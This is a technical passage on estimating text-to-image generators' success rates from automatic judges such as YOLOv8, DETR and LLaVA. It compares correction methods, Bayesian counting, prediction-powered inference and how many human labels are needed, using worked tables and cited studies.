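YOLOv8 puts Stable Diffusion 3.5 two points ahead of FLUX.1-dev. If its verdicts were all correct, 10,000 pictures each would make that order more than 99% certain. The human labels favour FLUX.1-dev and leave only a 28% probability that Stable Diffusion 3.5 is better. (Saaro and colleagues report complete certainty in favour of Stable Diffusion 3.5 for DETR and LLaVA too, but the counts of both judges have FLUX.1-dev ahead.)

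The labelled pictures show where each judge went wrong:

| Generator | Error | YOLOv8 | DETR | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Failed a correct picture | 5 of 61 | 4 of 61 | 13 of 61 |
| | Passed a wrong picture | 10 of 39 | 6 of 39 | 9 of 39 |
| Stable Cascade | Failed a correct picture | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| | Passed a wrong picture | 1 of 95 | 0 of 95 | 0 of 95 |
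| FLUX.1-dev | Failed a correct picture | 9 of 65 | 3 of 65 | 7 of 65 |
| | Passed a wrong picture | 3 of 35 | 2 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

LLaVA on Stable Cascade is an example of the breakdown. Its estimated tpr and fpr are both 0, so the formula gives 0/0.

#### Borrowing another generator's error rates

Reusing a judge's error rates from one generator saves labelling pictures for the next, but it can give the wrong corrected count. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, YOLOv8 had a true positive rate of 56/61 = 0.918 and a false positive rate of 10/39 = 0.256. Using these rates to correct its count of 0.588 for FLUX.1-dev gives (0.588 − 0.256) / 0.662 = 50%. Error rates measured on FLUX.1-dev itself give 65%, the same as the human count.

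For Stable Cascade, the borrowed rates give (0.101 − 0.256) / 0.662 = −24%, which is impossible. Nearly all of Stable Cascade's pictures were wrong, and YOLOv8 passed only a tenth of its pictures overall, so it can't have passed a quarter of the wrong ones. The difference in fpr between Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev could partly be chance, because each sample had so few wrong pictures, but chance can't explain the difference between the borrowed fpr and Stable Cascade's.

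Lee and colleagues show that a correction remains valid for a new set of pictures if tpr and fpr stay the same, even if p changes. That condition can easily fail, as the animal counts show, and a failure can reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models on exam questions. In one case, applying one model's error rates to both put the worse model ahead, with an interval that excluded the right answer.

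### The Bayesian version, step by step

The simple formula treats tpr and fpr as exact, although a hundred labels leave them uncertain. It also ignores the direct evidence about p in those labels. Saaro and colleagues use a method called Bayesian Classify and Count, which handles both problems. For YOLOv8 and FLUX.1-dev it works as follows:

1. People accepted 65 of 100 pictures. This gives a distribution for p, Beta(66, 36), which is centred near 65% and has most of its mass between 55% and 74%.
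2. YOLOv8 passed 56 of the 65 correct pictures and 3 of the 35 wrong ones. This gives Beta(57, 10) for tpr and Beta(4, 33) for fpr.
3. Each possible combination of p, tpr and fpr predicts a pass rate for the unlabelled pictures. The method calculates how probable YOLOv8's actual count would be under that prediction.
4. It multiplies this probability by those of the three values from steps 1 and 2, draws many combinations in proportion to the result, and keeps their values of p.

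The combination p = 0.65, tpr = 0.86 and fpr = 0.09 predicts a pass rate of 59%, close to the actual 58.8%, so it gets a high weight. With p = 0.75 and the same tpr and fpr, the predicted pass rate is 67%, which the count rules out. A p of 0.75 could still fit the count if tpr were 0.76, but the labelled pictures make such a low tpr unlikely.

For each corrected estimate, Saaro and colleagues publish the variance and the position in the human distribution. The percentages below are calculated from those values, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets.

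| Generator | People alone | With YOLOv8 | With DETR | With LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 61 (51–70) | 58 (50–65) | 61 (55–67) | 61 (53–69) |
| Stable Cascade | 5 (2–11) | 8 (3–15) | 9 (4–15) | 4 (0–14) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 65 (55–74) | 65 (59–71) | 64 (60–69) | 64 (58–70) |

The three judges' corrected rates for FLUX.1-dev are nearly equal, whereas their raw rates ranged from 58.8% to 63.3%. The intervals for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev still overlap a good deal, so 20,000 pictures and 200 labels aren't enough to tell which model is better.

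Saaro and colleagues report that the correction made the estimate less consistent with people in only one case, YOLOv8 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the estimate fell from 61% to 58%. That judgement may be too harsh. YOLOv8 passed 66 of the 100 labelled pictures and people passed 61, which suggests that the true rate on the full set is below YOLOv8's raw rate of 61%. The paper's measure of consistency also compares each estimate with the same 100 labels used to make the correction, so it can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

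The estimates for Stable Cascade with YOLOv8 and DETR rose for a similar reason. YOLOv8 passed 5 of the 100 labelled pictures but 10% of the full set. A random sample of 100 would contain five or fewer passes only about 6% of the time, so the labelled sample was probably unlucky. The intervals for this generator are rough because the published variances are inconsistent with the published values of a machine verdict.

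### What a machine verdict is worth, and how many labels are needed

Saaro and colleagues value the verdicts by calculating how many human labels alone would give an equally narrow distribution for p, then subtracting the 100 labels they already had. DETR's 9,900 verdicts on unlabelled FLUX.1-dev pictures were worth about 270 extra labels, or one label per 37 or so verdicts. This was the best result in the picture test. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, DETR's verdicts were worth 111 labels, while LLaVA's were worth 39, or one label per 250 or so verdicts. LLaVA's verdicts on Stable Cascade were worth −33 labels, so using them widened the distribution.

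Extra human labels make the detector's verdicts more useful because they allow more precise estimates of its error rates. In a simulation with a true positive rate of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 0.06, raising the human sample from 100 to 500 increased the value of 10,000 detector verdicts to that of about 480 human labels.

Lee and colleagues give a lower figure, about 200 labels for an interval narrower than ten points, but it applies to a favourable case. Their judge has a tpr of 0.9 and an fpr of 0.3 and reports a rate of 30%, so the corrected rate is 0 and the interval is cut off there. If the same judge reported 70%, their variance formula implies that an interval of that width would take about 540 labels, half of them on correct pictures. Labelling random pictures and ignoring the judge would take about 340. The simple correction can therefore need more labels than using no judge,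 which is a good reason to use a method that also counts the labels as direct evidence about p.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's count without dividing by tpr − fpr. It takes the judge's average over the unlabelled pictures and adds the average difference, human label minus judge's label, on the labelled ones. This gives 0% + 5% = 5% for LLaVA on Stable Cascade and 60.8% − 5% = 55.8% for YOLOv8 on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

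Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with people less often than the generator succeeds, using it can at best halve the number of human labels needed for an unbiased estimate. The proof assumes that people label a random sample, and it covers any yes-or-no judge, though they tested it on language models. The limit applies to GenEval's judgments of Gemini's pictures in the 2025 audit, where GenEval agreed with people on at most 82% of the pictures and people accepted 93%.

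The basic version of the method can be wasteful. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) recommends having people label everything if the judge's mean squared error exceeds the variance of the human labels. For yes-or-no verdicts, the error is the share of pictures on which the judge and people disagree, and the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share the generator gets right. If the generator is right 95% of the time, the variance is 0.0475, so a judge that errs on 10% of the pictures doesn't help the basic version. A version that gives the judge less weight would still save about a quarter of the labels.

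### When most "missing" flags are wrong

A developer may care more about which pictures to fix than about the overall rate. Suppose a generator leaves out 5% of requested objects, and a detector is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the object is there. Of 1,000 requested objects, 50 are missing, and the detector flags 45 of them as missing. It also flags 95 of the 950 that are present. Only 45 of its 140 flags (32%) are correct, even though the detector is right 90% of the time.

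With d as the share of missing objects and e as the detector's error rate in both directions, the share of correct flags is

(1 − e) × d / [ (1 − e) × d + e × (1 − d) ]

The share falls as the generator improves, even if the detector stays exactly as good:

| Requested objects missing | Flags that are right, 10% errors | Flags that are right, 4% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 86% |
| 10% | 50% | 73% |
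| 5% | 32% | 56% |
| 2% | 16% | 33% |
| 1% | 8% | 20% |

An error rate of 4% is realistic for a recent judge under good conditions. In *BabyVision* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts matched people's on 96.1% of 280 generated pictures, but it could compare each picture with a solution marked by a person. A judge that can compare the picture only with the prompt will often do worse. The last row is realistic too, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew 99% of the requested objects in GenEval 2.

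Such flags can still save work. In the first example, someone who checks the 140 flagged objects finds 45 of the 50 missing ones without looking at the other 860. Redrawing every flagged picture automatically is riskier, because about two-thirds of the flags are for objects that are already there.

A second judge helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it also has a 10% error rate, the two would both flag about 41 of the missing objects and 9 or 10 of those present, so about 81% of the shared flags would be right. Two detectors trained on the same photographs will probably share many mistakes, which would make the gain smaller.

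### Without any labels

A reported rate r doesn't by itself limit what p could be, because the judge could have any tpr and fpr. But if we assume that tpr is at least t and fpr is at most f, then p lies between (r − f) / (1 − f) and r / t. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, YOLOv8's counts give a range for p of 0% to 13% for Stable Cascade, 41% to 73% for FLUX.1-dev, and 44% to 76% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Stable Cascade is clearly the worst, but the other two can't be ordered because their ranges overlap.

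The risk is that the assumption is false. YOLOv8's error rates in the labelled samples were within those limits for all three generators, but LLaVA's weren't. LLaVA's count of zero for Stable Cascade would give p = 0, although people accepted five of the hundred pictures.

Comparing judges can reveal errors without labels. YOLOv8 passed 1,006 of Stable Cascade's pictures and LLaVA passed none, so one of them must be wrong about each of those 1,006. A developer can also run a rough version of the absent-object test without labels by checking for detections of things unrelated to the prompt, such as a giraffe in pictures of a kitchen, though false detections may be more common for objects that resemble something in the picture.

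Without human labels, a judge is often used mainly to rank models. *TECCI* (2026), a benchmark of image editing, recommends its automatic judge for ranking models when human ratings can't be obtained, although the judge matches people's overall verdict only 74.7% of the time and scores two of the criteria too high. But the judge's designers used human ratings to adjust the spread of its scores, so the result doesn't show how well an unadjusted judge would do.

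Labels for older generators can sometimes replace labels for a new one. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings from eight versions of a Gemini judge on the pictures from Gecko. Its statistical model is first fitted to the machine ratings to estimate how prompts and generators differ, and then to a small set of human choices to estimate which of those differences matter to people. A tenth of the human labels, fewer than two per prompt, was enough to separate some of the four generators on particular skills. The method also predicted average scores for generators whose pictures had no human labels. In simulations, it worked with judges that shared a bias as long as they were otherwise varied, but did worse when they were near-copies of each other and disagreed with people.
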